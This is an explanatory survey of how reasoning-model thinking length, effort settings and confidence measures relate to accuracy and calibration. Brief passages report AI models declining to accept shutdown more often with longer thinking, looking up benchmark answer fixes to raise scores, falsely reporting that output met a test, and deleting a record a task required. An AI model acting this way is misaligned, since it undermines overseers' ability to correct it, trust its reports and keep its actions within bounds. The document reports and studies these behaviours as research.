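# Longer reasoning, wrong answers and miscalibrated confidence in language models

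## How models spend thinking time and how their confidence is measured

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks either the most likely token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by those probabilities. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 popularised the design in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later with a published training recipe. Raschka (2026) explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that the model attempts mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check, and receives a reward for a correct final answer in the right format. Although the reward does not depend on the chain of thought, models trained this way still learn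 to write out intermediate steps, backtrack and correct mistakes. Raschka warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally.

A reasoning model writes its thinking tokens between an opening and a closing marker, then writes its answer. The closing marker is a token, so the model stops thinking when it generates that token, whether or not it has solved the problem. Software can also insert the markers. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, switched reasoning off in seven small open-weight models by inserting an empty reasoning block, and in other runs ended it early by appending the closing marker. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a variant in which the software stops the thinking at a chosen length and inserts a sentence about the user's limited time, after which the model answers from its reasoning so far. Qwen's developers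 did not explicitly train for this ability, which appeared after they trained one model both to think and to answer directly.

### Limits, budgets and effort settings

A token limit caps how many tokens a model can generate, including its thinking. Generation stops at the limit even if the model hasn't answered. OpenAI warns developers that a request can hit the limit before any visible text appears, in which case they pay for the reasoning and get an empty response marked "incomplete". The company suggests allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first. An uncapped run has no token limit, or one so high that the model never reaches it.

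A thinking budget covers only the thinking tokens. It can be a request, which the model may not follow exactly, or an enforced limit. In Anthropic's developer guide *Extended thinking*, the budget is a target, and a separate limit on total output stops the model. Google likewise warns that its Gemini models may overshoot or undershoot a budget. A request in the prompt is even weaker. When Twist and colleagues asked seven models to use at most 8,000 thinking tokens, only one exceeded that figure substantially less often, and its rate fell only from 36% to 22%. Researchers who need a firm budget therefore use budget forcing. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the software inserts the closing marker when the budget runs out and appends the word "Wait" if the model would otherwise stop too soon. A forced final answer is one demanded from a model that has used up its budget without answering.

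Reasoning effort is a setting, such as low, medium or high, that changes how long a model tends to think. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and on Claude models it also affects the visible reply and the use of tools. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject a fixed token budget, and Google recommends levels over budgets from Gemini 3 onwards.

Effort levels are convenient for customers, but they make the effect of longer thinking hard to measure because the same level can produce different amounts of thinking in different models. "High" on Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, doesn't produce the same amount as "high" on Claude Sonnet 5. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, changing the effort level also changes the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the conversation, whereas a cap changes only the number of thinking tokens.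 *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret the words "some" and "or", therefore bases its claims about the amount of thinking on capped budgets alone. Longer thinking can raise or lower accuracy, and evidence of either effect is cleaner when it comes from budgets rather than effort levels.

### Four ways a run can end

A run settles when the model ends its reasoning and commits to one answer, right or wrong. Wrong answers include illegal answers, which break the rules of the task, such as a chess move that the position does not allow. A cut-off run reaches the token limit while the model is still producing new reasoning. The model can also get stuck in a loop, repeating the same text until it reaches the limit.

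Cut-off runs and loops both hit the limit without an answer, so researchers have to distinguish them by their text and decide what counts as repetition. Twist and colleagues take the last 64 characters of the reasoning, find their nearest earlier occurrence, and follow the repeating pattern backwards until it breaks. They call it a loop if the repeated region spans at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, classify a response as a loop if any 30-gram (30 consecutive units of text) appears at least 20 times. Both tests can miss a model that keeps deriving the same fact in different words, so the resulting loop rates are probably too low.

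Twist and colleagues found loops in 94% of the runs that used up a 32,000-token limit without finishing their reasoning. A larger limit would probably have led only to more repetition in most of those runs.

*Put the World Back* (2026), on reasoning about time series, sorts unanswered runs more finely, into those where the model was still doing new analysis, those where it had stated a conclusion and then reopened it, and those where it ran out of room while writing up its answer. The distinction matters because runs in the second group did contain an answer at some point, possibly the right one.

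How often each ending occurs depends heavily on the task. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target, and made them too hard for the models. Between 57% and 68% of the failures, depending on difficulty, were plausible derivations containing an error. For example, when asked to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9, DeepSeek-R1 gave an expression that equals 0.6 and claimed that it equals 0.3. Another 30–40% were endless new attempts, and literal repetition fell from 13% on the easiest puzzles to 2% on the hardest. Loops were therefore a minority of the runs that never reached an answer, whereas in the coding study they were the overwhelming majority. Greedy decoding may partly explain the difference, since Twist and colleagues used it and Pipis and colleagues found that it makes loops more likely. A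 model could also decline to answer, but only one of the five models that Guan and colleagues tested ever did so without prompting, in under 1% of cases.

### What a single score hides

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so a confident error, an unfinished proof and a response that repeats one sentence for 20,000 tokens all get the same score.

The damage can be extreme. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and changed nothing but the token limit. At 8 tokens the model scored 0.08%, and at 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18%. The share of responses that hit the limit fell from 100% to 0.2%. Nobody would set a limit of 8 tokens on purpose, but the same effect at a milder dose is easy to miss. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, ran the same model on the same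 problems with thinking switched on and a limit of 512 tokens, and it scored 56.9%. They split that figure into its parts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha_c F + \alpha_t (1 - F)$$

Here $F$ is the share of runs that finish, $\alpha_c$ the accuracy of those runs and $\alpha_t$ the accuracy of the rest. Only 37.4% of runs finished, and 99.0% of those were right. The other 62.6% hit the limit, and 31.8% of them were right, thanks to a scoring rule that fished an answer out of the unfinished text. Put together, 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% gives 56.9%. A reader who saw only the total might conclude that the model reasons badly about school mathematics, when nearly every wrong answer came from a run that never finished. (The 99.0% flatters the model somewhat, because the runs that finish early are mostly the easy problems.)

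Comparisons of scores can also mislead. *ThinkBit* (2026) tested compressed versions of a small Qwen model on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and no forced final answer, one version scored 39.0% and a rival 27.8%. When both had to give a final answer after 16,000 thinking tokens, they scored 41.0% and 41.4%. The two were about equally good at the mathematics, and the first version's earlier lead came from finishing its answers more often.

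Errors can rise even when a model's score improves. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of models must act together on a simulated bomb, turning on thinking with a cap of 4,096 tokens raised Qwen-3.8-Flash's success rate from 20.4% to 30.6% over 216 episodes. Timeouts fell from 75 to 41, but wrong actions rose from 97 to 109. Most of the gain came from more teams getting as far as acting.

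As an easy remedy, Verma asks all benchmark developers to publish the token limit, the distribution of actual lengths, the share of runs that reached the limit and the stopping conditions. *ArgGYM* (2026), a test of logical argument, already reports truncation and missing answers beside its main score, so readers can see that Qwen3.5-0.8B scored near zero with 99.2% of its responses cut short.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

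The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it how likely it is to be right. Its answer, in words or numbers, is its stated confidence, which papers often call verbalized confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to give each option of a multiple-choice question a number between 0 and 1, and rescaled the numbers if they didn't add up to 1. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The numbers are also coarse. On one set, 91.4% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models. Stated confidence can also drift as a model reasons for longer.

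A researcher with access to the model's token probabilities can read confidence from those instead. One method takes the probability of the answer token, such as the letter C. Another shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of each word's variants, with and without capitals, so that spelling doesn't distort the result. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines stated confidence with token probabilities. It lets the model begin a stated confidence with "0." and then averages the ten possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities, which gives a continuous value instead of a rounded one.

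The probability of the answer token is hard to trust as a measure of confidence in reasoning models. Once the chain of thought contains "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, even if the argument was weak. Michael and colleagues had planned to score token probabilities against the truth in their main analysis but dropped the idea for this reason. A token probability measures how predictable the next piece of text is, and predictable text need not be correct or even useful. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that 220 and 284 are amicable numbers (each is the sum of the other's proper divisors), then alternated between the two facts until it hit its limit of 8,192 tokens. Every token in the second half of that run had a log-probability above the run's average. Pipis and colleagues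 describe the same feedback, in which each repetition makes the next one more probable.

The remaining method, which papers call self-consistency, is to run the model several times on the same question and measure how often the answers agree. It doesn't require access to the model's internals or a stated confidence, but it multiplies the computation by the number of samples, and if the model makes the same mistake every time, the answers will agree perfectly. Papers also use the term for different quantities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* uses it for the average stated confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer, rather than the share of samples that gave that answer.

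*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared all three measures on the same questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. On 50 graduate-level science questions, agreement tracked correctness best, with a rank correlation of 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the True/False method. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. On 50 problems from the AIME, a school mathematics competition, none of the measures was much use. The model got almost all of the problems wrong, and it gave a readable stated confidence on only three, averaging 92%.

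### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Overconfidence is the amount by which a model's average stated confidence exceeds its accuracy. The models in the study by Michael and colleagues were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

An average can hide a lot. A model that is 20 points too sure on half its questions and 20 points too unsure on the other half has no overconfidence at all. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancelling. It sorts answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size:

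$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Ten equal bins is the usual choice, and Michael and colleagues added an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%. Because ECE ignores the sign of each bin's gap, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. When Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and the chance that the guess was within a given number of years, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had similar ECEs of 0.063 and 0.085, but Claude Sonnet 4 was underconfident by about 4 points and GPT-4o was overconfident by about 5.

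The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a model answers twenty questions. It states 90% confidence on ten of them and gets six right, then states 60% on the other ten and again gets six right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.30 in the first group and matches it in the second. Each group holds half the questions, so the ECE is half of 0.30, or 0.15. Average confidence is 75% and accuracy is 60%, so the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. For the Brier score, the squared errors sum to 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30 in the 90% group and 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40 in the 60% group. Dividing the total of 5.70 by 20 gives a score of 0.285.

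Discrimination is whether a model states higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong, which neither ECE nor overconfidence measures. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) defines it as the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. Ties count half, 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The twenty answers above include 12 right and 8 wrong, which makes 96 pairs of a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 24 pairs, lower in 24 and the same in 48, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 and the model's two confidence levels don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

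A model can be well calibrated even if its stated confidence doesn't show which answers are right. Suppose a model answers 12 of 20 questions correctly and states 60% confidence on all of them. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence doesn't help a reader tell the 12 right answers from the 8 wrong ones. Conversely, a model that states 100% on every right answer and 80% on every wrong one is badly calibrated, but a reader who knew this pattern could identify every error.

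| Twenty answers, twelve right | ECE | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 90% and ten at 60%, six right in each group | 0.15 | 15 points | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| All at 60% | 0 | 0 points | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| Right answers at 100%, wrong ones at 80% | 0.32 | 32 points | 0.256 | 1.0 |

The Brier score mixes the two properties, so it can rank the uninformative model in the second row above the perfectly discriminating one in the third. AUROC depends only on the order of the figures, so it also suits token probabilities and other scores not meant as a chance of being right. The sources of confidence seem to complement one another when measured by AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for stated confidence, 0.79 for agreement and 0.88 for the two combined, averaged over models and three sets of mathematics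 tasks at the largest number of samples.

All of these metrics require an answer, so runs that never reach one are usually excluded. Michael and colleagues left out responses they could not parse, including incomplete ones, and then kept only the questions that every model had answered successfully. This left 86 of 230 logic questions from the American law school admission test. Models' confidence is probably least reliable on the questions they fail to finish. If so, published figures make the models look somewhat better calibrated than they are.

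## Accuracy as the thinking budget grows

Longer thinking raises accuracy on most of the tasks researchers have tried, steeply at first and then more slowly. On some tasks the gains stop almost immediately. Accuracy falls on a few others, several of which were designed to make it fall. It is hard to tell whether the extra thinking causes these drops, because models also tend to write more when their reasoning has gone wrong.

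### Where longer thinking helps

Some problems take many steps to solve. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) derives the minimum amount of thinking that several such problems require, such as finding the majority value in a list, and tests models on them. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 soon dropped to random guessing as the problems grew. With reasoning on, at any effort level, it was almost always right, and its thinking grew in proportion to the size of the problem, as the theory predicts. The models could solve an easier problem, finding the largest number in a list, without thinking, and when they did think, they didn't think longer about longer lists. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on majority problems fell to about 75% on the larger lists, even though it used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on lists of 101 items.

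Training a model to think at length can also greatly improve accuracy, though not on every task. *BeyondBench* (2025), which generates fresh puzzles so that models can't have memorised them, includes results for Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to write long chains of thought. On puzzles that ask for a set of true and false values satisfying every condition in a list, Phi-4 scored 25.9% with about 1,100 tokens per answer, and Phi-4-reasoning scored 55.0% with about 5,900. But when the task was to place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, Phi-4 scored 25.0% and Phi-4-reasoning scored 6.8%. The reasoning version followed the instructions for its answer only 15% of the time on that task, which may explain much of its low score.

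*Concise-9B* (2026) gives a more detailed curve. Its researchers generated one chain of thought per problem and took an answer at successive points along it. On a hard set of problems, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B rose the whole way:

| Thinking tokens | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | Up to 80K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 56.7 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 73.2 | 75.7 |

Accuracy rose by 5 or 6 points with each doubling of the thinking budget from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, so each extra token added less than the one before.

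Higher effort levels also help with mathematics. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on four benchmarks. On the 2026 AIME, with 30 problems and ten attempts at each, seven of the eight models gained between 3 and 25 percentage points from their lowest effort level to their highest. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 72.3% to 97.3%. The exception, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 96.3% to 95.3%.

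McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested far larger budgets. Most of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They ran up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks, with between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. On five of the benchmarks they compared the result with the score at the budget that evaluators usually allow:

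| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64K | 5M | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16K | 10M | 0.3 |

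On the sixth benchmark, a set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

These budgets covered more than thinking. Each call to a model could use at most 16,000 thinking tokens, and the rest of the budget went to more turns, more tool use and more submissions, up to 999 per attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, so the curve could not fall as the budget grew. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The study is strong evidence that models find more right answers with more computation, but much weaker evidence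 that their final answer will be right.

The same distinction applies to a well-known example of large-scale AI reasoning, the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI published on September 8, 2026. The problem is one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and the proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they used 880,000 agent-hours, equivalent to one agent working for about a century.

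A model working through a single chain of thought carries its mistakes forward and must decide for itself when an answer is good enough. With thousands of agents, a dead end wastes only one agent's time. A computer also checked the finished proof, and a proof checker rejects an invalid argument however plausible it sounds. Failed attempts do no harm if one attempt succeeds and a checker can recognise it. The proof is therefore a poor guide to what one model would achieve by thinking for a century.

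### Where the gains stop

On many tasks, nearly all the benefit comes from the first stretch of thinking. *PointerBench* (2026) tests how well models find the right spot on a computer screen. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.5% with reasoning disabled, 77.3% at low effort and 77.7% at medium. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) found that scores changed even less on simple tasks such as sorting and adding up lists, where they were already too high to rise much. GPT-5 scored 97% at both medium and high effort. The older o3 scored 97% at low, medium and high, while writing about 8% more tokens at the higher settings.

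Training can also cause a plateau. *Budget Internalization* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning under a fixed token budget. One base model's accuracy rose from 0% at the smallest test budget to 78% at the largest. After training with a budget of 4,000 tokens, its accuracy was 17% at the smallest budget but levelled off at 48%. The model had learned to work within its training budget and gained almost nothing from a larger one.

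Some reported losses come largely from time and token limits rather than worse reasoning. In *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025), GPT-5's score on a set of spatial puzzles dropped to 52.5% at high effort because 28 of the 118 questions ran past 15 minutes or hit the token limit and were counted as wrong. Without them the score was 68.9%, the best at any effort level, although the remaining questions were probably easier.

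*LOLPlay* (2026) has models play the video game League of Legends in real time, where a slow player can lose even if every decision is sound. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of slow play from that of poor decisions. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports that limiting thinking to 13,000 tokens raised that model's score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, from 80.3% to 82.8%. Its developers suggest that the cap may have cut short some repetitive loops.

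### Inverse scaling

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models become less accurate as they think longer, a pattern known as inverse scaling. They didn't find it on standard arithmetic tests such as GSM8K, so they built their own tasks.

The researchers varied the length of thinking in two ways. In the controlled setup, the prompt contained a phrase ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", and for Claude and open-weight models it also gave a number of tokens. OpenAI's models used their built-in effort levels. In the natural setup, the prompt didn't mention a budget. The researchers collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

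The first task was very easy, and the answer was always 2. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange" and end by asking how many fruits you have, with one to five distractors in between. The distractors were either irrelevant mathematical statements about probability or snippets of Python code. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no thinking, but with long thinking its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractors and to about 80% with code. DeepSeek-R1 did far worse in the natural setup. With five mathematical distractors, its shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%. OpenAI's o3 was steadier with mathematical distractors, and in the controlled setup its accuracy with code distractors improved with longer thinking.

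The chains of thought show how the errors arise. Models followed a distractor, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractor. They also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is sensible on most exam questions. In another version of the test, the researchers worded trivial questions to resemble famous paradoxes. One prompt described a room of people with a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday and then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday paradox and applied its mathematics. Adding distractors to these questions made o3 more accurate, apparently because the distractors hid the resemblance to the paradox.

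The second task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, such as study hours, sleep hours and stress. Study hours had by far the strongest correlation with grades in the real data (0.73). Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours without thinking, but with longer thinking it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Qwen3-32B improved with longer thinking, and several other models showed no clear trend. When the prompt included examples of other students with their real grades, Opus 4 still relied mainly on study hours at every budget.

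For the third task, Gema and colleagues used 200 logic puzzles in which a solver has to match people with their attributes from a list of clues. The models had 16,000 tokens, and even the largest puzzles need only about 6,400 if the solver never backtracks. In the natural setup, Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all did worse in their longer answers. In the shortest answers, the models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they tried one arrangement after another and kept rechecking deductions they had already made. In the controlled setup, however, Opus 4 improved, then declined, then recovered as its budget grew, and most of o3's changes were within the margin of error.

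The researchers also asked models about being shut down. With longer thinking, the share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. These figures come from multiple-choice answers, and Sonnet 4's output often included doubts about whether its preference was real. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

These results show that longer thinking can lower accuracy, even on a question a small child could answer. The researchers chose the tasks to expose failures, so we can't tell from the results how often this happens in ordinary use.

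### Higher effort and lost tasks

A model's average score can rise with more effort even as it fails some tasks it solved with less. Sun and colleagues found that on Terminal-Bench, which has 89 command-line tasks, each of their eight models failed at least one task at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high effort, it gained five tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73. On graduate-level science questions, a model called Inkling gained 16 questions overall between low and medium effort, but at medium it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low.

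Chance alone can produce such losses, because each model tried each Terminal-Bench task only once per level and models don't give the same result every time. If a model has a 50% chance at a task regardless of effort, it will pass at the lower level and fail at the higher one in a quarter of comparisons. Repeated attempts reduce this problem but don't remove it. If a task counts as solved when any of four attempts succeeds, and each attempt has a 20% chance, the task will still appear lost 24% of the time. Sun and colleagues checked their result on a separate set of 113 programming tasks with four attempts each, and still found losses, but at rates comparable to chance. The study therefore shows that users can't count on higher effort to keep every earlier success, but not that higher effort made any particular task harder.

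The original version of SWE-Bench Pro left the official fix for each bug in the project's history, where a model could look it up. GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both levels. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 25 points from low to extra-high effort on the original version but lost about 7 on the corrected one. These figures are rough because they come from only 44 tasks, but much of the apparent benefit of extra effort on this benchmark seems to have come from looking up the fixes.

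More effort also led to more checking, which didn't always help. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest-effort run reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the official test showed that it didn't. The low-effort run passed the test. In another task, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort rewrote a project's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep.

Other recent comparisons also find that the effect depends on the model. *CaveBench* (2026) asks six-step questions about physical apparatus shown in images. From low to high effort, OpenAI's Sol improved from 59.5% to 74.0% on 200 questions, while a Gemini model fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol's results also varied by apparatus, rising from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but falling from 70% to 50% on a test of stress in transparent materials. Each apparatus had only ten questions, so the fall amounts to two answers.

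*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. Kimi's pass rate fell from 52% to 27% on 28 tasks that called for initiative. At high effort, it wrote 26% more tokens per run on those tasks but made 54 tool calls instead of 89. It may have reasoned at length instead of acting.

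### Does longer thinking cause the errors?

Long answers are wrong more often than short ones, but that doesn't prove that length causes the errors, because hard questions make a model both think for longer and fail more often. *Concise-9B* reports that, on one set of problems, the model it introduces was right in 96% of its shortest chains of thought and in only 44% of those that reached the 32,000-token limit. But in the same study, Qwen3.5-9B became more accurate with each increase in thinking length on a fixed set of problems.

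Researchers can rule out question difficulty as an explanation by comparing long and short answers to the same question. Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sample More to Think Less*, testing Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus on the 2025 AIME. For 72% of the questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, longer answers were more likely to be wrong than shorter ones. The figure has since become popular, and *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that models think for too long. The 72% is a share of questions, not the error rate of long answers. The 2025 AIME also has only 30 problems, and chance alone would give about 50%.

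Even this comparison does not fully answer the objection. In one of two attempts at the same question, the model can make an early mistake, run into a contradiction, go back and try something else. It then ends up with an answer that is both long and wrong, but the confusion caused the length. Gema and colleagues' natural setup has the same weakness, and their results suggest that it matters. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the counting task fell from 70% to 30% only when the model chose its own reasoning length, not when the researchers asked for more or less thinking.

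Setting the budget in advance avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses the length before the model starts reasoning. Claude Opus 4 still lost accuracy on the counting and grades tasks under this design. However, the word "ultrathink" may change how a model approaches a question as well as how long it thinks, and Gema and colleagues found only a modest link between the budget they requested and the amount of thinking that resulted. Part of Opus 4's drop also occurs between no thinking and some thinking. Still, question difficulty and early slips can't explain the drop, so longer thinking probably caused some of the errors.

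Budget forcing is a stricter test because it makes the model continue where it would have stopped. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested it on a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Adding the word "Wait" barely changed the model's accuracy on the hard problems of the 2025 AIME, from 34.7% to 34.6%, and raised its accuracy on the easier problems of GSM8K from 88.6% to 91.0%.

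*Concise-9B* takes answers at different points along a single chain. This compares each chain with itself, which controls for the difficulty of the question and the luck of the start. By that measure, more thinking clearly improved accuracy on average, at least for one model on one hard question set. More chains went from wrong to right than reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

Much of the thinking in long responses may neither help nor harm accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that in more than half of the correct responses to MATH-500 problems, the model kept writing after first reaching the right answer. In one example, it solved the problem in 500 tokens and then wrote another 452.

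### One long chain or several short ones

A model can also use its thinking budget for several shorter attempts at the same question. Whether this is more accurate than one long attempt depends on the method for choosing the final answer.

Many studies avoid having to choose among several attempts by using pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of *k* attempts is right. McFadyen and colleagues used it to compare one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total number of tokens. At the largest budgets, splitting the tokens raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, and on HealthBench from 50.1% to 78.4%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, it added less than 3 points and helped only near the top of the budget range, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude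 Opus 4.6 all did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt.

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found something similar with older, smaller budgets. At around 3,500 tokens, the model did better with normal thinking when each method had one attempt, but better with its thinking phase skipped when each had two or more.

Pass@k is a fair measure if something can check the answers, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. Even then, longer reasoning can matter more than a second try. On the 113 programming tasks, Sun and colleagues let models retry after a failed check. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.6% of tasks with two low-effort attempts, at an average cost of $1.69, and 79.9% with two extra-high-effort attempts, at $6.04. Starting at low effort and retrying at extra-high, it solved 76.8%, at $3.80. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna solved 2.8% of tasks with two low-effort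 attempts and 70.6% with two extra-high ones.

When nothing can check the answers, the usual method is a majority vote, in which the most common answer wins. A vote is much more demanding than pass@k. Suppose that a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and assorted other answers otherwise. The chance that ten attempts include the right answer is

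$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^{10} \approx 0.97$$

so pass@10 looks excellent. The vote will usually choose the wrong answer, and adding attempts makes that more certain. A right answer needs only to be more common than any single wrong one. With the same 30% chance, it would normally win a large vote if the other 70% were scattered over many different answers.

For this reason, the accuracy of a single attempt isn't enough to predict the result of a vote. On the hard problem set in *Concise-9B*, Qwen3.5-9B scores 73.2% with one chain of 32,000 tokens. The same number of tokens allows eight chains of 4,000, which score 56.7% each. If the model always solves the same 56.7% of problems and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest, a vote among the eight also scores 56.7%, well below the long chain. If each chain instead has an independent 56.7% chance of solving each problem, and all the wrong chains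 on a problem give the same answer, the vote scores about 64%, still below the long chain. If the wrong chains all give different answers, it scores about 99%. These vote scores are calculated from assumptions, and real models fall somewhere between the extremes.

Attempts by the same model are likely to share errors when the question points towards a particular mistake. For example, a model that recognises the birthday paradox in one attempt at Gema and colleagues' disguised paradoxes will probably recognise it in the next, and a vote can't correct a misreading that most attempts share. Voting works better against accidental slips, such as a dropped minus sign, which tend to produce a different wrong answer each time.

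## How a wrong answer survives further reasoning

A misreading can also survive inside a single chain of thought, because a reasoning model generates each token from everything before it, including its own earlier conclusions. If an early line contains a mistake, later lines, including any checks, tend to build on it.

Suppose a problem reads: "A tank holds 120 litres of water. Each hour, a pump removes a quarter of the water that remains. How much is left after two hours?" The pump removes 30 litres in the first hour and 22.5 in the second, so the answer is 67.5. But suppose the model's first line is "The pump removes a quarter of the tank, 30 litres, every hour." It takes 60 from 120, gets 60, and then checks its answer three times:

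1. It repeats the calculation. A quarter of 120 is 30, twice 30 is 60, and 120 − 60 = 60.
2. It works backwards. Adding 30 litres for each hour to the final 60 gives 120, which is the right starting amount.
3. It tries another method. Two quarters make a half, and half of 120 is 60.

The arithmetic is right every time, but all three checks start from the model's first line rather than the question, so they test only whether 60 follows from that line. Rereading the words "that remains" in the question would expose the mistake.

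There is good evidence that models rely on their own conclusions in this way. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested models on answering questions from supplied documents. Deleting Qwen3-4B's chain of thought just before it answered changed 44.8% of its answers on one benchmark, while deleting all the documents changed 24.0%. Most of the chain's benefit came from its last line. When that line contained a wrong conclusion, the model often followed it over the evidence. Evidence helped most when the model received it before writing a conclusion.

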